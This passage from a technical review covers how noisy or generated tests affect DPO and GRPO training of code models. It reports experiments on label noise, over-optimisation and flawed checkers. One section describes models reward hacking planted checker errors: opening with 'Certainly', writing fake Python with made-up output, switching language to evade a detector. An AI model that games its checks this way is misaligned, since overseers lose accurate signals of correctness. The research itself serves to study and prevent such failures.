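| Most tests passed against fewest | 31.1 | 49.4 |
| CodeDPO's weighted score | 38.0 | 51.8 |

The order matches how well each method ranked programs on HumanEval. The rank correlation between a method's scores and true correctness, as estimated by the benchmark's own tests, was 0.61 for the all-or-nothing rule, 0.77 for the count and 0.86 for the weighted score. Methods that labelled programs more accurately produced better models, and even training with the all-or-nothing rule was slightly better than no training.

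Training on randomly labelled pairs made the model much worse. If labels favour each program equally often, the ideal margin is zero and the model should not change. But a real dataset contains each comparison once, with one label, and training ran for up to ten passes over the data. The researchers also added a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen program, which will often be a bad one when the choice is random. Either factor could explain the drop.

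Part of CodeDPO's gain comes from imitation rather than from preferences. Its programs come from a stronger model, and imitating the best of them was enough to raise the 1.3B model's HumanEval+ score from 28.7 to 35.4, more than two-thirds of the way to CodeDPO's 38.0. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) studies what imitation and DPO each contribute, and proposes a mixture of the two that matched or beat existing methods on six kinds of code preference.

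PLUM avoids this confound for the programs because the model being trained writes them. Training on imitation of the passing programs alone lowered HumanEval+ scores for three of six models, by up to 8.5 points, while KTO on both passing and failing programs raised scores for all six, so the failing programs evidently provided useful information. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the overall gains ranged from 0.4 to 11.8 points.

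Accurate labels do not guarantee a gain either. Zhang, Diao and colleagues created failing programs by adding bugs to passing ones, for example by swapping operators or shifting a loop by one. Most of these labels should be right, yet training on them lowered the average score of all four models. Using the tests that came with CodeContests also produced no gain, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of the tasks. So a null result or a decline is weak evidence of bad tests unless the programs and tasks stay the same.

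The range of tasks may also matter. Code-Optimise, an earlier method, draws its pairs from only 384 MBPP tasks. When Zhang, Li and colleagues reproduced it with about 100,000 pairs, HumanEval+ scores fell for six of eight models. This result deserves some caution because they propose a competing method.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO uses no scoring model or test during training, because the labels are already fixed. The model therefore cannot keep searching for new ways to score well, but it can still over-optimise, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. They used GPT-4 to measure how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

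This win rate rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results, though a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well. With a weak constraint, the model often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model declined almost at once, and the 6.9B model held up better.

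For DPO, the usual training measures, loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly, had little relation to the win rate. This is a problem for anyone who uses the loss to decide when to stop training, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did when they kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the pairs placing too few constraints on the model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two pairs, one with the first answer preferred to the second and one with the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely. That includes the case where both have probability zero and the model always gives the third answer, which no label supports. In a small simulated task with only one pair, and so no conflicting labels, the trained network also moved substantial probability to sequences absent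 from the data.

Code might differ from summaries, whose quality is a matter of degree and is judged by GPT-4. DSTC trained for one pass over the data, PLUM for three and CodeDPO for up to ten, but none of them plots true correctness against distance from the original model. PLUM comes closest, by running repeated rounds in which the updated model writes new programs. On LeetCode problems, these rounds scored between 0 and 1.6 points higher than ordinary PLUM training.

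### Labels for single functions

When a whole program gets a single label, one faulty function causes all the others to be labelled as failures too. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses generated tests to label the functions separately. A strong model splits a trusted solution into several functions and writes tests for each. The researchers keep only tests that the trusted function passes and that depend on its output. The model in training fills in the function bodies, and the researchers insert each of its functions into the trusted program and run that function's tests. Training combines a KTO loss for the functions with one for the whole program, whose label comes from the dataset's existing tests.

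The paper reports relative improvements over ordinary KTO of up to 11.5 per cent, but the absolute gains are small. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the score on hard BigCodeBench tasks rose from 11.5 to 12.8 per cent, or two tasks out of 148, and the LiveCodeBench score rose from 11.6 to 12.7 per cent. Scores on easier benchmarks barely changed. The advantage on the two hard sets recurred in three runs with different random seeds, whereas DSTC's evidence lacks such repeat runs.

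The labels look accurate. Replacing the functions that failed their tests with trusted versions repaired 74.9 per cent of failing programs, compared with 32.9 per cent for randomly picked functions and 1.2 per cent for functions that had passed. Between 1,194 and 1,428 training examples per model came from programs that passed the dataset's tests but contained a function that failed its generated tests. Ignoring these conflicts removed most of the benefit, so the generated tests were probably catching faults that the dataset's tests missed.

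Nechnech and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini label the functions by reading them. It agreed with the tests on 94.1 per cent of failing functions but only 52.2 per cent of passing ones, and training on its labels gave worse results than training on labels from the tests. However, the researchers could check every test against a trusted solution, which DSTC and CodeDPO lack.

### Random flips and recurring errors

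Most studies of noisy preference labels flip labels at random, but generated tests can make systematic errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives that if a share q of the labels favours answer A over answer B, the best DPO margin for A over B is log(q/(1 − q)). When A is truly better and 20 per cent of labels flip at random, the best margin is log 4, or about 1.4, which is smaller than it should be but still favours A. Even with 45 per cent flipped, it remains slightly positive. A wrong test that always favours B makes q zero, so training pushes the margin towards minus infinity, and more pairs from that test only reinforce the error.

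Running a generated test repeatedly doesn't correct a wrong expected output, because the result is the same each time. Repetition is useful for measurements that vary between runs. *SkelDPO* (2026), which builds preference pairs to make programs faster, runs every program 50 times to get stable timings.

Robust DPO is a correction for random flips. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the method assumes that every label flips with the same known probability ε, and replaces the ordinary loss L with

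[(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on the true labels. It fails at ε = 0.5, where labels carry no information. But on any single pair, the formula strengthens the push towards the given label, by a factor of 1.67 at the start of training if ε is 0.2. It relies on correct labels elsewhere to cancel the wrong ones, but on the median task every pair containing A and B favours B, so there are no correct labels to cancel them.

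*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) drops the assumption that all pairs have the same error rate. The method uses the model's current margin to estimate whether a label is right, reversed or uninformative, then trains with the label, against it or towards a margin of zero, respectively. The researchers flipped 5 to 30 per cent of labels at random in a chat dataset. At 30 per cent, their 1.5B model beat a model trained by DPO on clean labels in 61.9 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark, compared with 56.9 per cent for the next best method. That benchmark has only 80 questions, so the difference between the two methods is four questions.

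The method's weakness with generated tests is that it relies on the model to detect bad labels. If the model has learned the test writer's misreading, its margin will match the wrong label and the method will treat that label as right. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the model and its starting version share systematic errors. DSTC's setting makes such shared errors more likely.

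*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a more realistic kind of noise that flips labels more often in close cases than in clear ones. Its labels record which of two pairs shows the stronger preference, not which program or answer is correct. Weak tests resemble this noise in that they miss subtle faults rather than obvious ones. But the flips in that experiment are still random, whereas a test suite without even-length lists misses Program B's fault every time.

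## When do errors in test rewards slow training, and when do they ruin it?

In reinforcement learning, unlike training on fixed preference pairs, the tests score new programs as the model changes, so a mistake that is rewarded early can become more common and then be rewarded more often. A few test errors could therefore ruin a long training run. Whether they do depends less on how many test results are wrong than on whether the model can learn a general habit that lets incorrect programs pass.

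### How eight programs become an update

Most recent work on code uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task the model writes a group of programs, the tests give each program i a reward rᵢ, and the method turns the rewards into *advantages*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then changes each program's probability in proportion to its advantage, raising it if the advantage is positive and lowering it if the advantage is negative.

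Suppose that only a full pass earns a reward, and that two programs in a group of eight pass, both of them false positives. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each false positive gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.58, so training reinforces only wrong programs. This happens on the median task with the wrong third test whenever a group contains two copies of Program B. Any copies of the correct Program A are among the other six, and training discourages them as strongly as it discourages Program C.

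Now suppose a third, correct program passes. The mean reward rises to 0.375, and all three passing programs get an advantage of 1.29, because the formula uses only the rewards and doesn't distinguish the correct program from the two false positives. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on training.

Even with equal advantages, A and B may not keep their relative shares. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models each kind of program as an option with its own probability. Among options that earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start slowly crowds out the rest, because the model samples and reinforces it more often. With the two weak tests, that would favour A, which starts at 30 per cent, over B, which starts at 20.

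### Random errors and the factor J

Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong program earns the reward, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct program doesn't. On average a correct program earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves this difference, J, unchanged. After dividing by the standard deviation σ, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong programs is J/σ. J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for perfect tests, 0 for tests that pass correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative for tests that pass wrong programs more often.

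Tests that reject 40 per cent of correct programs and accept 20 per cent of wrong ones have a J of 0.4. If 30 per cent of the model's programs are correct, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong programs is about 0.86, compared with 2.18 for perfect tests. Training still favours correct programs, but less strongly.

Rad and colleagues work out where this leads. If w is the share of wrong programs and η the learning rate, then in their simplest model w changes at the rate

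−η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Only J can change the sign of this expression. When J is positive, w heads towards zero however noisy the tests are, and when J is negative, w heads towards one. False negatives slow the final stage of training. Without them, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but with them it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Making w ten times smaller late in training therefore takes ten times as many steps with false negatives, compared with about three times as many without them. The model also has to write some correct programs to begin with, since training can't reinforce programs the model never samples.

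When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, its accuracy on other tasks rose if J was positive and fell if J was negative. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, so slower learning usually means a worse result. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, these runs ended with a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

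Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of random errors in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP tasks, rewarding each program for the share of the three tests it passed, and flipped some of the test results at random. They drew new flips each time a task came up again. The table gives results for flips that reversed every test result in a group at once. Each score is the average of two evaluations late in training, on 90 other tasks with no flips.

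| Groups flipped | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.8) |
| 20% | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| 30% | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| 40% | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 35.5 | −53.5 (runs too varied for a useful interval) |

The losses look negligible at noise levels up to 20 per cent, but the intervals include a loss of almost three points. Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a general threshold for tolerable noise.

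Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A, and 1 − 2p is exactly J when both error rates equal p. At 20 per cent, then, the average push still has 60 per cent of its strength and the right direction. (The calculation leaves out a penalty for answers without a code block, which the flips didn't touch.)

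J doesn't fully predict how even random errors affect training. The researchers also tried flipping one test's results across the whole group, all the results of a single program, or single results. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, all of these have the same J, but the best scores were 89.1 for whole groups, 89.3 for one test across the group, 86.4 for single programs and 85.4 for single results. Flips that affect only some programs in a group can change which one ranks highest. Most of these scores are averages of only two runs.

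The errors a language model makes when judging programs are less random than flipped rewards. In a further experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced test runs with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1, not far below the 90.0 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge from the same series, Qwen3 8B peaked at 70.4 early in training and ended at 65.2, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

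That looks like over-optimisation, and the researchers say the result is consistent with it. But there was only one run per judge, and the two curves come from different tasks, with the judge's scores taken from the training tasks and the true scores from the 90 others. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of the correct programs. A larger share of the programs the small judge accepted were wrong, perhaps partly because the model it was training wrote worse programs.

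### Delay, plateau and collapse

A systematic error, unlike a random one, can become more frequent during training, because the model can learn to trigger it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds by adding errors to a perfect checker. They used arithmetic questions, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that they always knew the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new questions after 500 steps of training.

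| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
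| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors and the formatting error mostly caused a *delay*, in which the model learns more slowly but gets close to the clean result, although OLMo's 80.0 is still some way from it. The formatting error did little damage because the model soon stopped using the mark. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

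When any answer containing "Certainly" was rewarded, the model learned to open with that word and then worked through the sum as usual. Once every answer contained it, every answer received the reward, so all the advantages were zero, learning stopped, and accuracy plateaued.

Rewarding the word "python" caused a collapse. The model wrote Python-like code and made up the output, rather than just adding the word to a normal answer, so the reward reinforced a way of answering that almost never gives the right number.

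J can't explain this. Both rules still accepted every right answer, so the false-negative rate was zero and J was 1 − a, which is never negative. Under the two-way model of correct and wrong answers, training should have stalled at worst. But training selects ways of answering, and the model can't reliably produce correct answers. Careful working that succeeds one time in five gets an average reward of 0.2, whereas writing "python" gets 1 every time. When the checker accepted only half of the wrong answers containing "python", the model stopped exploiting the rule and training was nearly as good as with a clean checker.

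Egashira and colleagues capture the difference between the two words with a measure they call *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage a perfect checker would have given the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table gives four examples.

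| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding the phrase "To the result" led to a plateau because the phrase tends to accompany correct working. Rewarding "Reason step by", which comes from the instructions, led the model to repeat the instructions without giving an answer. "Let me verify" also accompanied worse answers, but it was rare enough that training came to favour correct answers without it, and the phrase became less common.

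"To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common before training, so the checker's error rate at that point would hardly have distinguished them. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right number. This checker makes strictly fewer errors on any given set of answers, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because it taught the model to aim too high or too low. The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two models did not harm it.

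The same patterns appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. These results all come from arithmetic with planted errors. It is harder to pass a test suite by inserting a keyword, because the suite runs the program rather than examining its text.

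### An experiment with naturally weak tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether the ordinary gaps in a public test suite do similar damage. Zhang preregistered the study, recording the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the original MBPP tests and another on only the tests that MBPP+ adds. Everything else was the same: 250 tasks, groups of eight programs, a reward only for a full pass, no KL penalty, 400 steps and five random seeds.

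The copy trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training than the copy trained on the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 tasks from MBPP and HumanEval that neither had trained on. The copy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher (90 per cent interval −0.42 to 0.74). Before training, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would count as harmless, and the result is well within that limit.

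The margin is wide, though, because training raised scores on unseen tasks by only about two points in either case. A true gap of 0.74 points would still be about a third of that gain. Zhang says five seeds can't reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Zhang also tried to predict on which tasks the reward would go wrong. In an audit before training, the model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted the proportion of false positives among each task's rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after allowing for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other 173. The audit needs only 16 programs per task, but it misses small gaps. Programs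 written during training revealed false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit.

This study is also the source of the MBPP audit that Gupta and Joshi cite. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such false positives, using written rules and a human decision on each, and found that only 47.57 per cent (95 per cent interval 36.4 to 60.5) were truly wrong. In the other cases, an extra test rejected correct code, used an invalid input, required one of several reasonable conventions or hit a time limit. The figure was 68.84 per cent under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests.

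Two other small models went through the same procedure, with similar results.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False positives that were truly wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Groups with a pass in which every pass was a false positive | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

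The 63 per cent for Llama has had the least checking and includes code that wouldn't run at all.

The last row describes the situation in the worked example, where the whole upward push goes to wrong programs. This happened in about one group in eight, so it could have done damage, but false positives did not become more common. For the Qwen model, they made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

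The untrained models also made similar mistakes. Zhang sampled new programs from them on 11 tasks with persistent false positives and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common in this filtered set as among the trained model's false positives. Zhang concludes that the weak tests select mistakes the model already makes rather than introduce new ones. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single mistake, and there is no sign yet of the crowding-out that Rad and colleagues predict.

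A likely reason for the mild outcome is that these mistakes share no pattern that a model could learn. One program mishandles an empty list and another deletes too many characters, but both come from genuine attempts to solve the task, as correct programs do. That makes the mistakes more like "Certainly" than "python". Zhang's data fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

On unseen tasks that the audit had flagged as poorly tested, the Qwen copy trained on the original tests did worse by 1.60 points, which might suggest harm limited to such tasks. However, Zhang made this comparison only after seeing the data, and five tasks account for 60 per cent of the difference. The DeepSeek copy trained on the original tests did better by 1.39 points.

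Because 400 steps may be too few for a model to discover an exploit, Zhang ran a second preregistered experiment of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using the same 250 tasks and three seeds for each set of tests. The share of groups in which every pass was a false positive didn't grow for either model. The evidence is good for DeepSeek, since the experiment could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, but weak for Llama, since it would have missed a rise of four points over the full run 63 per cent of the time.

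The results apply to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to very short programs. A stronger model might find shortcuts that these can't. Because people wrote the original MBPP tests, the tests are mostly weak rather than wrong, so correct programs were nearly always rewarded and J stayed positive. But generated tests with wrong expected outputs can make J negative on particular tasks. On the median task with the wrong third test, no copy of A gets a full pass but two in seven of the wrong programs do, so J is −2/7, or about −0.29. As B replaces C, J falls towards −1. J can be negative on some tasks even when its average over many tasks is positive, and the same is true of μ.

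### Rewarding part of a pass

One response to unreliable test suites is to reward the share of tests passed. Suppose a group on the median task contains two copies of A, two of B and four of C. Under the full-pass rule, A gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as C. Under the pass-rate rule, A gets 0.30, B gets 1.51 and C gets −0.90, so training at first makes A more common. But the advantage is relative to the group, so once C has gone and the group is half A and half B, A gets −1 and B gets 1, and training makes A less common.

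If the tests are sound, partial credit is supposed to help when no program passes all of them. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compares the two rewards on competition-style problems, with 16 programs per group and 768 steps. The table gives the average percentage solved across all unseen problems. RLOO is like GRPO, but it compares each program with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

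| Model and method | One attempt: full pass | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: full pass | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the first of these models learned faster early on under the pass-rate reward, but none of the four ended up clearly better, and all did slightly worse with 16 attempts. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching from the pass rate to full passes after a third of the training.

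The pass rate does give a more detailed signal. Among groups whose programs didn't all get the same reward, 77.5 per cent had at least three different reward values. But this signal didn't reliably steer training towards correct solutions. When the researchers took 392 tasks on which no program in the group fully passed and made one small training update, the probability of a known correct solution barely changed on average.

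One of their examples shows why. The task is to replace each entry in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the entries together and then divides by each one, which creates enormous numbers. It passes 84 per cent of the tests before running out of time, and no small change would fix it. Another program takes nearly the right approach but fails every test because of a slip. Training on the pass rate favours the first program, even though the second is closer to a correct solution.

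DeepSeek-R1 sorted the failed programs into near misses and dead ends. The best-scoring dead end outscored the best-scoring near miss on 36.5 per cent of the 318 tasks that had both. On 57.4 per cent of all 392 tasks, at least one dead end got a positive advantage while at least one near miss got a negative one. The second figure depends heavily on the sorting model and its instructions. With GPT-5.4 or stricter instructions, it dropped to as little as 21.5 per cent, while the first stayed between 29 and 37 per cent.

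These experiments used established test suites, whose makers had checked at least some of them against reference solutions. The results support preferring full passes when the tests are sound, but they provide little evidence about suites in which a wrong test makes a full pass impossible.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some papers conclude that imperfect rewards are good enough for training, while others conclude that they ruin it. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of this conflict disappears once we separate errors by whether they are random and, if not, whether the model can learn to trigger them.

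In one of the optimistic results, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped at random for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 after clean training. In one of the pessimistic results, replacing reference answers with the model's own wrong answers lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors match mistakes the model already tends to make, much as a generated test can contain the same misreading as the program it checks.

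Training settings explain another disagreement. Rad and colleagues predict a full recovery from random errors, but a different study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. With such a penalty, the model settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the original model. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so extra training may never close the gap.

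Some findings don't fit the theory. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the same model rose to 65.8 and then fell to 50.5 with no errors added, so part of its fragility may have nothing to do with the tests.

The choice of model could also make bad rewards look harmless. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen series. In one of them, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, and one suggestion is that Qwen had already seen the benchmark's questions. Whatever the cause, improvement in a Qwen model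 trained with faulty tests is weak evidence that the tests did no harm.

Errors in generated tests can fall on either side of Gupta and Joshi's dividing line. A wrong expected output on a single task gives the model little to generalise from, but a misreading repeated across hundreds of tasks rewards the same habit each time.

A wrong expected output can also cause both false negatives and false positives. Egashira and colleagues tested such a combination with a checker that rejected answers in English and otherwise accepted anything containing "Certainly". The first rule alone delayed OLMo's training and the second alone made it plateau, but together they made it collapse completely. Qwen's training was only delayed under both rules, because the model switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly".

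## Do more, harder and more varied tests help?

Since the most damaging errors come from gaps and recurring mistakes in the tests, an obvious remedy is to write better tests. "Better" can refer to at least four properties, which do not coincide on the median task.

- *Number* is how many tests the suite contains. A hundred odd-length lists are no better than one at exposing Program B, which returns the lower middle value, because B is right on all of them.
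- *Difficulty* is how much an input demands of a program. A shuffled list of 999,999 numbers will defeat a program that sorts slowly, but B passes because the length is odd.
- *Variety* is how many distinct faults the suite can expose. The test `median([6,5]) == 5.5` is short and easy, and it catches B.
- *Independence* is how far the test writer's mistakes differ from the program writer's. A test writer who thinks the lower middle value is the median can write any number of long even-length tests, and B will pass them all.

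A test suite can count as better if it accepts fewer wrong programs, picks out a correct program more often, or leads a model trained on it to write better programs. Accepting fewer wrong programs doesn't guarantee the other two. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, for instance, the extended tests removed many false positives but added only 0.2 points on unseen tasks.

### Mutation testing and error patterns

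*Mutation testing* is one way to measure variety. It starts with a correct program and makes copies, called mutants, that each contain one small change. A test kills a mutant if the correct program passes the test and the mutant fails it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test in the suite kills. The table shows four mutants of Program A.

| Change to Program A | `median([3,1,2]) == 2` | `median([6,5]) == 5.5` |
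|---|---|---|
| Skip the sort | killed | survives |
| Return the lower middle value | survives | killed |
| Return the upper middle value | survives | killed |
| Divide the sum of the middle values by 3 | survives | killed |

A hundred tests on shuffled odd-length lists score 25 per cent here, and adding the one even-length test raises the score to 100. But the mutants are small slips in a correct program and may not resemble a model's real mistakes, such as misreading the task or choosing a slow algorithm, which would make the score less informative.

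Zihan Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, use real wrong programs instead. They record which programs fail each test, then divide the number of distinct failure patterns by the number of tests to get a diversity ratio. If the four mutants were the wrong programs, a hundred odd-length lists that each expose the missing sort would share one pattern, giving a ratio of 1 per cent.

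### How far does number go?

The clearest evidence that more tests help comes from *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* by Zeyao Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They had one model write 200 programs for each HumanEval+ task and another write 100 unit tests, then picked the program that passed the most tests. Each unit test bundles several inputs, and a program has to get all of them right to pass. With GPT-4o writing the tests, using more of them raised the share of tasks solved by about 11 percentage points when Llama3-8B wrote the programs and 5 when Llama3-70B did.

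The researchers excluded tasks for which the model wrote no correct program, and found that adding tests helped more on the harder tasks that remained. They therefore trained a small classifier to predict difficulty and gave harder tasks more tests. With the same total budget, this added at most about half a point on MBPP+. The gain may be small partly because their rule for dividing the budget uses the chance that b attempts at a task include a correct program, rather than the chance that b tests can identify one.

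CodeRM-8B is a test-writing model trained on tests that a reference solution passed and wrong programs failed. Using its tests to select among Llama3-8B's programs raised the HumanEval+ score from 53.6 to 72.0 per cent, as much as tests from a 70-billion-parameter model did. On LiveCodeBench the score rose only from 12.0 to 15.2 per cent, probably because there was often no correct program to select. These results all concern selection, and even with more tests, choosing among more programs made the result worse in one pairing of models.

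Extra tests stop helping when they resemble one another. Zihan Ma and colleagues describe this with the same formula that shows how correlation limits the value of a panel of judges. Suppose each test has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a given fault, and the average correlation between tests is 0.1. Ten tests then expose the fault about 69 per cent of the time and a hundred tests 87 per cent, but no number of tests can get above 89 per cent, which ten independent tests would reach.

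Their measurements show the same levelling off. On problems from the AtCoder contest site, 100 random inputs caught 82.9 per cent of wrong human submissions, while 50 inputs from their method, SAGA, caught 93.8 per cent.

### Hard inputs

Random inputs are especially bad at exposing slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which is fast enough on random trees because they are shallow. On a tree that is one long chain, the same program takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, so a test suite has to include something like that chain to reject the program.

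HardTestGen builds such inputs by prompting a language model to propose flawed solutions, work out where they would fail, and write a program that generates inputs meant to trigger those failures. The expected outputs come from human-written solutions. The table shows each suite's precision and recall on programs written by two models, averaged over four difficulty levels. Precision is the percentage of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the percentage of correct programs that the suite accepts. TACO is an existing set of competition problems with tests.

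| Test suite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: precision | Recall | GPT-4o: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 | 79.0 | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| Inputs a model wrote directly | 42.4 | 92.3 | 80.9 | 97.7 |
| … plus inputs from generator programs | 64.7 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 96.9 |
| … plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 96.5 |

The targeted inputs add 14.5 points of precision for the weaker model and 2 for GPT-4o. Each row also has more tests than the one above, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. But the number of tests can't be the whole explanation, because HardTestGen averages only 39 per problem. Randomly deleting 60 per cent of the tests reduced precision by 5.94 per cent for HardTestGen and 0.63 per cent for the official contest suites, so the official suites contain many redundant tests.

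In the experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTestGen's, with everything else the same. The table gives the percentage of 105 LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| HardTestGen tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The difference after ten attempts is eight problems. It supports the claim that better tests train better models, but not that harder tests do. TACO's tests also rejected at least a fifth of the correct programs these two models wrote, so the gain could come from rejecting fewer correct programs. When He and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate its own programs, even training on those that passed HardTestGen's tests lowered the one-attempt score from 38.5 to 36.0, though it raised the ten-attempt score to 60.0.

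Hard tests are more difficult for a language model to write when it must also supply the expected outputs. For one problem that allows up to 100,000 dishes of each kind, a method that writes inputs and outputs together never used more than five. Longer tests are more likely to contain a mistake, and the method's filter removes them. A program far too slow for the problem's real limits passed the remaining tests. DSTC faced a related problem, since a generated test that few programs pass is often wrong rather than hard.

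### Adding tests to an existing suite

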